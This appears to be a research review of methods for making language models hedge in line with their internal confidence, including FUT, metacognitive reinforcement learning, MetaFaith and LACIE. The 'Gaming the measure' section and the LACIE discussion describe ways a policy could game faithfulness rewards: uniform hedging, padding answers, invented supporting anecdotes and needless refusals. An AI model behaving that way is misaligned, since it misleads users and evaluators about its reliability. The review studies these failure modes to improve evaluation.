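The model first answers each question ten times. A smaller model checks each answer against the other nine, and the share that don't contradict it becomes its intrinsic confidence. A fixed scale, drawn from psychological research on how people interpret such words, then supplies the hedge. For example, confidence from 0.4 to 0.55 becomes "possible" and from 0.55 to 0.7 "likely." Finally, another language model works the hedge into the sentence. The capital of Tanzania might produce these training examples:

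| Answer | Times given | Agreement with the other nine | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodoma | 6 | 5 of 9 (0.56) | Likely |
| Dar es Salaam | 3 | 2 of 9 (0.22) | Unlikely |
| Arusha | 1 | 0 of 9 (0.00) | Impossible |

All ten sentences go into the training data, so the proportions of six, three and one stay the same. The model learns to add hedges without learning to prefer a different city. With so few samples, though, the hedges are imprecise. If one of the Dodoma answers had been Dar es Salaam instead, "likely" would have become "possible."

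The researchers trained three models on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, and measured cMFG on other questions from the same set.

| Method | Tülu3 8B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Prompt asking for uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| FUT, hedge added as a separate sentence | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| FUT, hedge worked into the sentence | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

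Only two of these scores exceed 0.75, which a model can get by hedging everything equally. But FUT teaches more than equal hedging, because the trained OLMo2 13B used the whole range of hedges from "impossible" to "certain." It also scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions.

Hedging slightly reduced accuracy. The best-scoring version of OLMo2 13B was 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points less accurate than with the ordinary prompt, and 3.0 to 6.6 points less accurate than with the prompt asking for uncertainty. The second comparison may be unfair to FUT, because the accuracy check searched the whole response for the reference answer, and a longer response can mention more than one candidate.

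The wording at the low end of the scale is a bigger problem for users. More than half of the trained model's answers on PopQA contained "impossible" or "almost impossible." Asked who directed a film, it replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This scores well on the measure because a reader would assign the claim a low probability. But the user asked who the director was, not who it probably wasn't, and "impossible" is too strong for an answer that came up once in ten attempts and could still be right. "I don't know, but my best guess is Bryan Elsley" would convey the same doubt and answer the question.

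FUT takes little compute by the standards of model training. Generating the data for both versions took 15 hours, and fine-tuning one model took about two and a half hours on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. Evaluating one model on about 1,000 questions, with GPT-5 as judge, cost around $25.

### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Training can reward a policy for matching its stated confidence to its intrinsic confidence, instead of having it imitate hedged examples. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a policy to follow every sentence with a confidence score from 0 to 1, and they convert the scores to words afterwards. They measure intrinsic confidence by the agreement among 32 answers that the policy writes to each training question.

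If sentence $i$ has stated confidence $c_i$ and intrinsic confidence $g_i$, the reward is

$$R = 12\,r_{\text{faith}} + r_{\text{cal}} + r_{\text{acc}} + 3\,r_{\text{format}}, \qquad r_{\text{faith}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(c_i-g_i)^2\big].$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $r_{\text{cal}}$ is a calibration reward based on the Brier score, like the one in RLCR, and $r_{\text{format}}$ combines two checks that the policy used the required layout. The method therefore still needs known answers, though they have little weight in the reward. In the three-claim example above, lowering the stated confidence in the second claim from 0.90 to 0.45 raises the reward by 0.99, almost as much as the direct reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

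The two smaller terms, which reward accuracy and calibration, still matter because a policy can become more faithful by changing its answers instead of its confidence scores. For example, if it learned to name Dar es Salaam every time with a confidence of 1, $r_{\text{faith}}$ would be perfect. The two terms discourage this, as does the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. In an early experiment, removing the accuracy reward cut accuracy on PopQA from 39 to 27 percent.

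#### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

The "metacognitive feedback" in the title refers to the policy's judgment of its own performance. After each answer, the researchers ask the policy how confident it is, from 0 to 1, that its stated confidence matches its true internal confidence. They compare this prediction, $F_{\text{pred}}$, with $F_{\text{gold}}$, the share of sentences whose stated and intrinsic confidence differ by less than 0.1:

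$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2.$$

Training favors answers whose reward is above the average for their group of 32. If an answer is more faithful than average, the researchers multiply the faithfulness part of its advantage by $1 + Z$. Suppose two answers are each half a point above average in faithfulness, and every sentence in both is within the 0.1 limit. If the policy predicts 0.9 for the first answer and 0.2 for the second, the first's half point grows to almost 1 and the second's to 0.68.

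Answers with below-average faithfulness get no such bonus, which closes a loophole the researchers identified. If self-assessment were rewarded separately, a policy could collect the reward by stating poor confidence scores and correctly predicting that they were poor.

The policy's own ratings also determine which questions it trains on. Before reinforcement learning, it answers questions from PopQA, hedging where it is unsure, and rates from 0 to 100 how well its wording matches its internal confidence. The 1,000 highest-rated and 1,000 lowest-rated questions become the training set. For Qwen3-8B, this selection gave a final score of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for random questions and 0.72 for the questions on which its hedging was measured as worst. With Llama, training only on highly rated questions left the policy overconfident where its answers varied most, while training only on low-rated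 ones left it underconfident where its answers were consistent.

#### From numbers to words

A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrites the answer. It receives the policy's sentences, a list of suitable hedges for each confidence score, and a description of the intended style or audience. Its instructions forbid adding, removing or changing any factual claim. This lets a developer adapt the tone for doctors or schoolchildren without retraining the policy.

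Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on ten datasets that include trivia, science, mathematics and questions with no answer. They compared the results with those from FUT and from MetaFaith, a prompting method. Their measure, cMFG*, is a version of cMFG that doesn't penalize a model for levels of confidence it never has. The table shows averages over the ten datasets.

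| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: cMFG* | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B: cMFG* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Same rewards, no self-assessment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Full method, numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| Full method, rewritten in words | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Large commercial models with a metacognitive prompt scored lower, at 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.61 for GPT-5, though they were far more accurate. The full method also preserved accuracy, while FUT lowered Qwen's by 17 points. The full method's score stayed between 0.80 and 0.81 when the researchers replaced PopQA with any of three other training sets.

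The paper's gain of "up to 63%" from self-assessment comes from Qwen, which scored lower than the original model when trained without self-assessment. The researchers report that ordinary reinforcement learning often produced garbled text after an unclosed formatting tag, so part of the gain may come from more stable training. Llama's gain was 9%. Some of that could come from the multiplier, which gives faithfulness more weight however good the self-assessment is. However, raising the weight of $r_{\text{faith}}$ from 12 to 25 in an early version lowered the score, which counts against this explanation.

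Training also seems sensitive to details that should matter little. Increasing the number of questions from 2,000 to 4,000 reduced Llama's score from 0.84 to 0.80. Replacing the squared difference in $Z$ with the plain difference gave a score of 0.77, replacing it with the three-quarter power gave 0.62, and replacing it with the square root gave 0.74. The lower score at the three-quarter power has no obvious explanation, so differences of several hundredths between methods may be partly luck.

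Reinforcement learning used only one dataset, but each model had already been fine-tuned on examples of the desired behavior from all ten evaluation tasks, which qualifies the claim that the training generalizes to the other nine. For this warm-up, the researchers collected 2,000 of each model's own answers, 200 per task, and wrote the estimated intrinsic confidence after every sentence. They fine-tuned the model on 1,800 of these and held out the rest for validation. Without the warm-up, Llama still scored about 0.8, but Qwen's average fell to about 0.69.

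The original Llama's baseline scores may have been carried over from the *MetaFaith* paper, because all ten scores on the new measure match, to two decimal places, those the paper reported for the same model on the old measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also both chose the hedges and judged how decisive they sounded, so its use of words like "probably" is likely to match its own ratings more closely than a reader's.

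Human annotators preferred the rewritten text to FUT's in at least 95 percent of comparisons on diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability to the context. These ratings concern style, and a natural-sounding hedge can still give the wrong impression of how sure the model is.

Each training run used six GPUs, four to update the policy and two to generate answers and judge their consistency. Judging 32 sampled answers per question takes a lot of compute. If the judge compares every one-sentence answer with the other 31, a single question takes 992 comparisons. With 16 answers per question, the estimates of intrinsic confidence were less stable and the policy did worse. After training, a user's question requires only one answer and one rewrite.

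### Prompting and rewriting without a reward

MetaFaith needs no training. Given a master prompt, a language model writes instructions for another model to reflect on its internal confidence and express it in its answer. A developer then places one of these instructions before every conversation. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the method, report improvements in faithfulness of up to 61 percent across 14 models. Human judges preferred its answers to those from a simple request for uncertainty 83 percent of the time.

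In the same study, 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 when they weren't asked to express uncertainty. With the best of several simple requests for each dataset, they averaged 0.50 to 0.62, and the wording of the request made little difference. Two methods for improving factual calibration cut GPT-4o mini's score on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.13 and 0.21. Developers who want a model to be factually calibrated and to hedge in line with its own uncertainty should therefore measure the two separately.

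In the later comparison on Llama and Qwen, MetaFaith did much worse than reinforcement learning and lost 3 to 4 points of accuracy. But a developer can try MetaFaith in an afternoon, and it works on models whose weights are not public.

Another option is to run FUT's labeling steps on each user's question instead of using them to create training data. The system would sample 20 further answers, count how many agree with each claim in the original, and add matching hedges. The claims would stay the same, and the hedges would be based on measured agreement instead of a learned estimate. This requires generating 21 answers per question and comparing them, which Eikema and colleagues consider too much computation for interactive use. It may still be worthwhile for a few important questions where a short delay doesn't matter.

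### Hedge words vary between readers and between answers

The measure treats decisiveness as a property of a sentence, but readers interpret hedges differently. Suppose a model has an intrinsic confidence of 0.62 in a claim and calls it "likely." $F$ is 0.98 if a reader takes "likely" to mean 60 percent, but 0.82 if the reader takes it to mean 80 percent.

Judge models only partly reproduce people's average ratings of hedges. *MetaFaith* tested several models and prompts and reached a correlation of about 0.67 with those ratings for short answers and 0.68 for longer texts. The scoring prompt from earlier work reached only 0.21 on the short answers. Eikema and colleagues report 0.92 for GPT-5, but they compared its scores with labels they had assigned themselves from a published scale like the one used in training. This shows that the judge can apply the scale, though a user who has never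 seen it may read the words differently.

The choice of hedging words makes little difference to training. When Eikema and colleagues replaced their hedges with a different set, in which "maybe" stood for 0.4 to 0.55 and "good chance" for 0.7 to 0.8, the score rose from 0.78 to 0.80. But they also adapted the judge's examples to the new words. A model can therefore learn either vocabulary, but its hedges still depend on the reader understanding the words the same way. A number avoids some of this ambiguity. A version of FUT that predicted confidence as a number did about as well as the verbal ones, and an application could translate its output into the words a particular user understands best.

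Trained models also use the words inconsistently. Asked repeatedly who directed *Anything Else*, the FUT model named Woody Allen and called it "certain" in one sample, "very likely" in two and "quite likely" in another, although its intrinsic confidence in the claim was the same each time. "Very likely" appeared in 7.5 percent of all the model's answers but in 26.6 percent of those that were less faithful than the original model's.

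### Gaming the measure

Hedging everything equally is the simplest way to exploit a faithfulness score, and cMFG* can make it easier. Suppose a model's intrinsic confidence is spread evenly from 0.6 to 1. If it always speaks with a decisiveness of 0.8, it scores 0.90, above every model in the comparison. Measuring the correlation between decisiveness and confidence would detect this, because a constant doesn't correlate with anything. *MetaFaith* reports a correlation below 0.25 between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets for 14 of the 16 models. Liu and colleagues plotted stated confidence against intrinsic confidence on PopQA for their newer method and found it similarly faithful at every confidence level, which a constant hedge could not achieve.

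A policy could also raise its score by padding its answers. The three-claim answer above has an $F$ of 0.82 before softening. Adding three obvious facts that the model always states, and states firmly, halves the average gap and raises $F$ to 0.91, although the misleading second claim is still there. Scoring each answer by its largest gap as well as its average would catch this.

Yona and colleagues worry about a subtler shortcut, in which a model learns to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure. This would do well on PopQA, where models answer questions about obscure subjects inconsistently, but the model would also hedge on obscure facts it happens to know. A developer could test for this by teaching the model a few obscure facts and checking whether it stops hedging on those questions but still hedges on similar ones.

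Developers can also make vagueness costly. The reinforcement learning method ClaimDiff-RL, for example, includes an ambiguity penalty. The danger is that such a penalty could fall on justified doubt as well, which is the fault that reward models trained on human preferences already have. Suppose a developer rewards a claim with $1-(D-C)^2$ and subtracts $\delta(1-D)$ for sounding unsure. The reward is then highest at

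$$D = C + \frac{\delta}{2}.$$

When $\delta = 0.4$, a policy whose intrinsic confidence in Dodoma is 0.4 does best by sounding 60 percent sure. On FUT's scale, it would say "likely" where it should say "somewhat doubtful."

A safer penalty on ambiguity would apply only to answers that make no definite claim. "The capital may be one of several cities" avoids the question and deserves a lower reward. "I'm not certain, but I think it's Dodoma" should not be penalized, because it names a city that a reader can look up.

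## Effects on helpfulness ratings and on users' decisions

Correcting confidence bias is worthwhile only if people still find the policy's answers helpful and make better decisions with them. Many of the helpfulness ratings have come from language models, while studies of decisions have tested whether people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

### Benchmark scores after correction

Leng and colleagues tested their policies on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions with follow-ups, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical queries. A language model grades each MT-Bench answer out of 10. On Arena-Hard, it compares each answer with a baseline model's, and the score is roughly the percentage of comparisons the policy wins.

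| Training | Llama3-8B: MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B: MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO or DPO | 7.34 | 10.0 | 7.65 | 9.2 |
| PPO | 8.00 | 14.6 | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| PPO, with confidence requests | 7.81 | 13.4 | 7.83 | 11.7 |
| PPO-M | 8.05 | 14.1 | 7.95 | 9.9 |
| PPO-C | 7.87 | 13.7 | 7.92 | 11.4 |
| DPO | – | – | 7.83 | 13.4 |
| DPO, with further training | – | – | 7.83 | 14.3 |
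| Calibrated DPO | – | – | 7.85 | 15.9 |

The differences between ordinary PPO and the two corrected versions are small enough to be chance. On Arena-Hard, the largest gap is 0.9 points, and a score of 14 percent on 500 queries has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On MT-Bench, the largest gap is 0.13, and an average over 80 questions has a standard error of about 0.2 if individual grades have a standard deviation of 2. The direction of the differences also varies, since PPO-C scored below PPO on both benchmarks with Llama and above it on both with Mistral.

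The Arena-Hard scores make a large loss in helpfulness unlikely. PPO raised Llama's score by 4.6 points, and PPO-C raised it by 3.7. Calibrated DPO scored highest of the Mistral policies, but only 1.6 points above further training without the confidence terms.

Asking for confidence scores during training may itself lower benchmark scores. With an uncorrected reward model, it lowered Llama's scores on both MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. Leng and colleagues suspect that repeating the same instruction made the training prompts less varied, and they found that MT-Bench scores tended to fall as more prompts contained the instruction. Mistral's results fit this explanation less well, because its MT-Bench score barely changed and its Arena-Hard score rose.

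These benchmarks provide little evidence of how people would receive an answer that ends with "Confidence: 3." The standard questions don't ask for a confidence score, so the results mainly show whether training damaged the policies' ordinary answers. PPO-M and PPO-C also act on the confidence score and not directly on the wording, so a policy could keep its benchmark score because its answers still sound as sure as before.

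The judges may also be biased toward confident answers, as reward models are, because they are language models that have usually been through similar preference training. The coding experiment by Findeis and colleagues suggests that surface features can affect such judges' ratings, but it didn't vary confidence, and the scores above don't show whether the judges mark answers down for hedging.

For most other corrections, including RLCR, RL-ARC, ConfTuner and *Rewarding Doubt*, the main results are accuracy and calibration on questions with known answers. A policy can keep its accuracy and still write answers that people find tiresome or hard to use. The stable RewardBench2 accuracy after probe removal is even less direct evidence of helpfulness, since it measures how a reward model ranks existing answers. Lin and colleagues did compare the helpfulness of whole policies, but they used a version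 of GPT-4 as the judge.

For methods that reduce false claims, Yona and colleagues recommend measuring the loss of helpfulness on well-known facts, reasoning, coding and creative work. A policy trained to refuse obscure questions can become evasive about well-known facts or less useful for the other tasks. The same test would suit corrections for confidence bias, because a policy that learns to hedge on trivia may also start hedging when it writes a cover letter.

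### Human ratings of hedged answers

Liu and colleagues had human annotators judge answers from their method, reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback. The annotators saw 120 requests, each with three possible answers from this method, three from FUT, and a description of the user. The user was a student preparing for a general knowledge exam, a doctoral student checking facts for a publication, or a consultant whose clients wanted advice on sensitive topics.

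The annotators strongly preferred the new method on all four criteria, including helpfulness, with high agreement (0.93). But both methods add hedges, so the ratings don't measure whether people would prefer answers without hedges. The same limitation applies to the finding that people preferred MetaFaith to a simple request for uncertainty.

Annotators also had to ignore whether the answers were correct and how long they were, though both matter to a user. "Helpfulness" meant whether the hedges would help someone decide how much to rely on the answer, which is difficult to judge without knowing if the answer is right. Annotators also saw three answers at a time, which makes repeated phrases more noticeable than they would be to a user, who normally sees only one.

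To test whether correction reduces helpfulness, researchers would need to show people answers from the same policy before and after training, without telling them which is which. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret.

### When a lower rating is a good sign

If raters give too much credit for confidence, a policy's helpfulness ratings should fall after a successful correction. Suppose a policy answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and states every answer without hedging. Two corrected policies give the same answers, but one hedges the 40 wrong ones and the other hedges 40 chosen at random.

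Raters who don't know the facts compare each corrected answer with the original. As in the earlier example of subtracting the effect of tone, they prefer an answer that sounds certain to an equally good hedged one 77 times in 100. When the two answers are identical, they choose each half the time.

| Corrected policy | Wins on right answers | Wins on wrong answers | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|
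| Hedges the 40 wrong answers | 50% | 23% | 39% |
| Hedges 40 answers at random | 39% | 39% | 39% |

Readers can use the first policy's answers to identify exactly which ones to doubt, while the second policy gives them no information about this. Raters still give the two policies the same overall rating, which is lower than the uncorrected policy's. A developer who kept whichever policy raters preferred would therefore discard the first policy, even though its correction is perfect.

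Reporting ratings separately for right and wrong answers solves part of the problem. If ratings fall only for wrong answers, that suggests the correction is working, whereas an equal fall for right answers suggests that the policy hedges indiscriminately. This requires verified answers, but a few hundred questions may be enough. Raters could also see the verified answer before they judge the wording. They would then have little reason to reward a confident mistake, but they might penalize a justified hedge because the answer turned out to be right.

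Not every fall in ratings for hedged answers is due to bias. Hedges make answers longer, and a user may have to read several qualifications before reaching the point. Some hedged answers also contain no usable recommendation. Someone who asks which of two laptops to buy has good reason to prefer a clear choice with one caveat over being told that it depends on their needs.

Yona and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that constant hedging creates friction and looks like incompetence, especially in coding and writing. They reply that their proposal concerns factual claims, not creative work, and that a long answer can mark one doubtful date or line of code without hedging the rest. The design is sensible, but they offer no user data showing that people like it.

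An experiment could test whether raters dislike doubt or unhelpful answers by showing different raters three versions of the same reply. For the Tanzania question, these might be "Dodoma," "Probably Dodoma" and "It could be one of several cities." If only the last version got lower ratings, raters would be objecting to the missing answer. If "Probably Dodoma" also got lower ratings when the model was often wrong about capitals, confidence bias would be the more likely cause, because that reply adds only one word and still gives the answer.

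Helpfulness ratings measure what users like, not what they do. A user may be annoyed by a hedge that helps them avoid a serious mistake.

### Training on what a listener accepts

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained language models on whether a listener would accept their answers, with the aim that the listener accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Anything in the wording that influences the listener's decision can then signal confidence, including tone and detail as well as explicit hedges.

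The method starts with 10,000 questions from TriviaQA. A "speaker" model writes ten responses to each question and indicates its confidence. A second model, the listener, estimates the probability that it would accept each response. The researchers instruct the listener to ignore its prior knowledge and remove the answer from the text, so that its estimate depends mainly on the wording. The listener accepts a response if the probability is above the median for the training data.

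They then check each answer against the known one and rank the responses to the same question:

| Example response | Correct? | Listener | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's definitely Dodoma." | Yes | Accepts | Joint best |
| "Dar es Salaam, but I'm only guessing." | No | Rejects | Joint best |
| "Dodoma, but I'm only guessing." | Yes | Rejects | Middle |
| "It's definitely Dar es Salaam." | No | Accepts | Worst |

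Responses with different ranks make a preference pair. The researchers collected about 14,000 pairs and used them for direct preference optimization.

Fein and colleagues propose that reward models rank every right answer above every wrong one, whereas this ranking puts a hedged wrong answer above a hedged right one. If it were used as the reward in reinforcement learning, it would reward deliberate errors, as the Brier score does on its own. The trained models don't seem to have learned to make such errors, since their accuracy on the questions they answered was generally comparable to that of the original models.

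The researchers first tested the result with the same listener model that had helped create the training data. In the next table, AUROC is computed using the listener's probability of accepting an answer as the confidence score. Precision is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall is the share of right answers that the listener accepted.

| Model and training | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Declined to answer |
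|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1% |
| Mistral-7B, correctness only | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 9% |
| Mistral-7B, LACIE | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 25% |
| Llama3-70B, original | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 13% |
| Llama3-70B, correctness only | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 12% |
| Llama3-70B, LACIE | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 33% |

Training on correctness alone produced only part of the improvement in AUROC, so the listener's decisions added useful information. The trained models also declined to answer far more often, although no training example contained a refusal. Refusals were concentrated on questions the original model tended to get wrong.

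These are base models, which have had no training for conversation. The chat version of Llama3-70B is closer to what people use, and its AUROC rose less, from 0.61 to 0.70. It also refused less often, on about 5 percent of questions, and its recall fell from 0.98 to 0.87.

#### The test with people

A model could learn wording that works only on the listener it was trained with, so Stengel-Eskin and colleagues repeated the test with people. They showed annotators Mistral-7B's answers to 100 TriviaQA questions, from before and after training. The annotators were five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification task, and they played a trivia game in which a teammate had supplied the answer. The researchers excluded responses to questions whose answers the annotator already knew, which left 79 from the original model and 78 from the trained one.

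| Model | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| LACIE | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

People accepted 76 percent of the original model's wrong answers and 41 percent of the trained model's, a statistically significant difference. Acceptance of right answers fell slightly, from 84 to 81 percent, but each figure is based on only 37 answers. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with a true fall of up to 20 points. The results may also depend on how the five annotators read hedges.

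The test doesn't isolate the effect of hedging. Some of the 24 wrong answers that people rejected may have been refusals, which nobody would accept. The same model declined a quarter of the questions in the automated test. The trained model also gave more details when it was right, and these may have persuaded people as much as its tone did.

Those details could be a problem because the correctness check covers only the final answer, usually one to three words, so training doesn't discourage invented details alongside a right answer. The researchers noticed that language models make up personal stories to support their answers, such as a memory of seeing a film at the cinema. LACIE rewards such a story when it persuades the listener and the answer is right.

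Training also made some of Mistral's answers less useful. On TruthfulQA, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, but its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. Replies such as "I don't know" generally get zero for informativeness. For example, when asked which number one single came from Diana Ross's album *Diana*, the original model correctly named "Upside Down," while the trained model replied that it wasn't familiar with her work and asked for more information.

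The model's confident answers could be unpleasant in a different way. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered December with 100 percent confidence and gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues concede that people may not want such a teammate, and they leave politeness to future work. They didn't collect helpfulness ratings from the annotators, so the experiment measures the benefit to people's decisions but not how much people would dislike the answers.

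### Hedges on the right turns and the wrong ones

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) changed an AI system's hedges while keeping its decisions the same. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person, the Helper, could see a target pattern and told the AI Worker, GPT-4.1, which pieces to place. The Worker chose from 24 easily confused pieces. The Helper might ask for "the pink spiral piece" when two pieces fit that description, and couldn't see which one the Worker had picked.

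Earlier research gave reason to doubt that hedges would help. Poelitz and colleagues cite Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), who found that people relied more on recommendations with high confidence scores but made no better decisions overall. The participants struggled with the same cases as the AI, so knowing when to doubt it didn't give them a better answer. Unlike those participants, a user who doubts an AI's answer about Tanzania's capital can look it up.

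A 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues tested phrases such as "I'm not sure," and accounts of its results differ. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues cite it as evidence that first-person hedges reduce over-reliance, while Poelitz and colleagues say that the hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy.

The puzzle study divided 210 participants in the United Kingdom into five groups of 41 to 43. Taking the Helper's point of view, they read a recorded exchange up to one of the Worker's messages. They then estimated how likely the Worker was to have chosen the intended piece, rated how confident it sounded, and said whether they would accept the move, undo it, ask about it or give a clearer instruction.

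One group saw the original messages, and another saw the same messages plus the Worker's board. A third saw messages that precisely described the chosen piece. The last two groups saw these descriptions with hedges added to some of them. For one of these groups, the researchers used the correct answers to add hedges to about half of the wrong moves and to none of the correct ones. For the other, they placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty.

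They measured that uncertainty by asking the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one and calculating the entropy of its probabilities, which rises as the probabilities spread over more pieces. The message included a hedge when the entropy was above 1.34, about the value for an even split among four pieces. They chose this threshold so that the model would hedge about as often as it was wrong across all the recorded moves.

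The table shows how often participants accepted each kind of move. The last column compares the groups using an illustrative score for 100 moves, of which 36 are right, as in the study. Accepting a right move earns 1 point, accepting a wrong one loses 1, and any other response scores 0.

| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | −22 |
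| With description | 78.6% | 57.1% | −8 |
| With description, hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | +3 |
| With description, hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | −10 |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | +4 |

With the original messages, participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often. The description alone significantly reduced acceptance of wrong moves, by 21 points, even though the Worker sounded just as confident as before. People can therefore make better decisions if the answer gives them something to check, even when its tone stays the same.

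Where wrong moves received hedges, acceptance fell further, from 59 percent with the description alone to 34 percent. This drop is significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.014). Acceptance of right moves fell from 79 to 74 percent, which could easily be chance. Across all wrong moves, hedged or not, the drop is only just significant (p = 0.049).

The model's own hedges worked much less well. Of the 42 moves they marked, 29 were wrong, a precision of 69 percent. On the 13 right moves hedged by mistake, acceptance fell from 87 to 49 percent. This drop is large, but it comes from few moves, and the researchers report no significance test for it. Across all right moves, acceptance fell by 18 points, which wasn't significant (p = 0.09). On the wrong moves that the model correctly marked, acceptance fell from 57 to 41 percent, which wasn't significant either (p = 0.22).

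The hedges' precision of 69 percent was only slightly better than chance, because 64 percent of the moves in the study were wrong. The model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.5 on the study's moves, compared with 0.65 over the full set of recordings. The experiment therefore tested hedges that carried almost no information about whether a move was wrong. A model whose confidence separates right from wrong answers well could do much better.

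Poelitz and colleagues found one reason for the weak signal. When they added pieces similar to the intended one, the models made many more mistakes, but their uncertainty barely rose. Their confidence often shifted to a single similar piece instead of spreading across several. A policy that assigns high confidence to Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania fails in the same way.

Asking a question can be more useful than hedging, because the reply may resolve the doubt. The researchers replayed the recorded instructions to newer models. GPT-5, when shown images of the puzzle, asked for clarification on 16.7 percent of the instructions. It asked twice as often when the original Worker had chosen the wrong piece as when the Worker had chosen the right one. GPT-4.1 asked on only 3.5 percent, too rarely to show any pattern.

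The paper concludes that the model's own hedges "can do more harm than good." They were clearly worse than hedges placed with knowledge of the answers, but no difference in decisions between the model's hedges and the description alone is statistically significant. Whether the model's hedges do harm also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In the illustrative scores, they do slightly worse than the description alone when both kinds of error matter equally. They do better if the harm from accepting a wrong move is more than about 1.5 times the benefit of accepting a right one.

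Participants also judged recordings, so their choices had no consequences and they never saw how a Worker responded to a question. Unlike someone asking about Tanzania, the Helper already knew the right answer and only needed to find out what the Worker had done. This probably made the descriptions more useful than they would be to a reader who doesn't know the facts.

The Worker was also wrong unusually often. If it had been right on 90 percent of moves and participants had reacted to its hedges in the same way, the hedges would have been worthwhile only if accepting a wrong move did more than about 24 times as much harm as accepting a right one did good. When a policy is right more often, more of its badly placed hedges fall on good answers.
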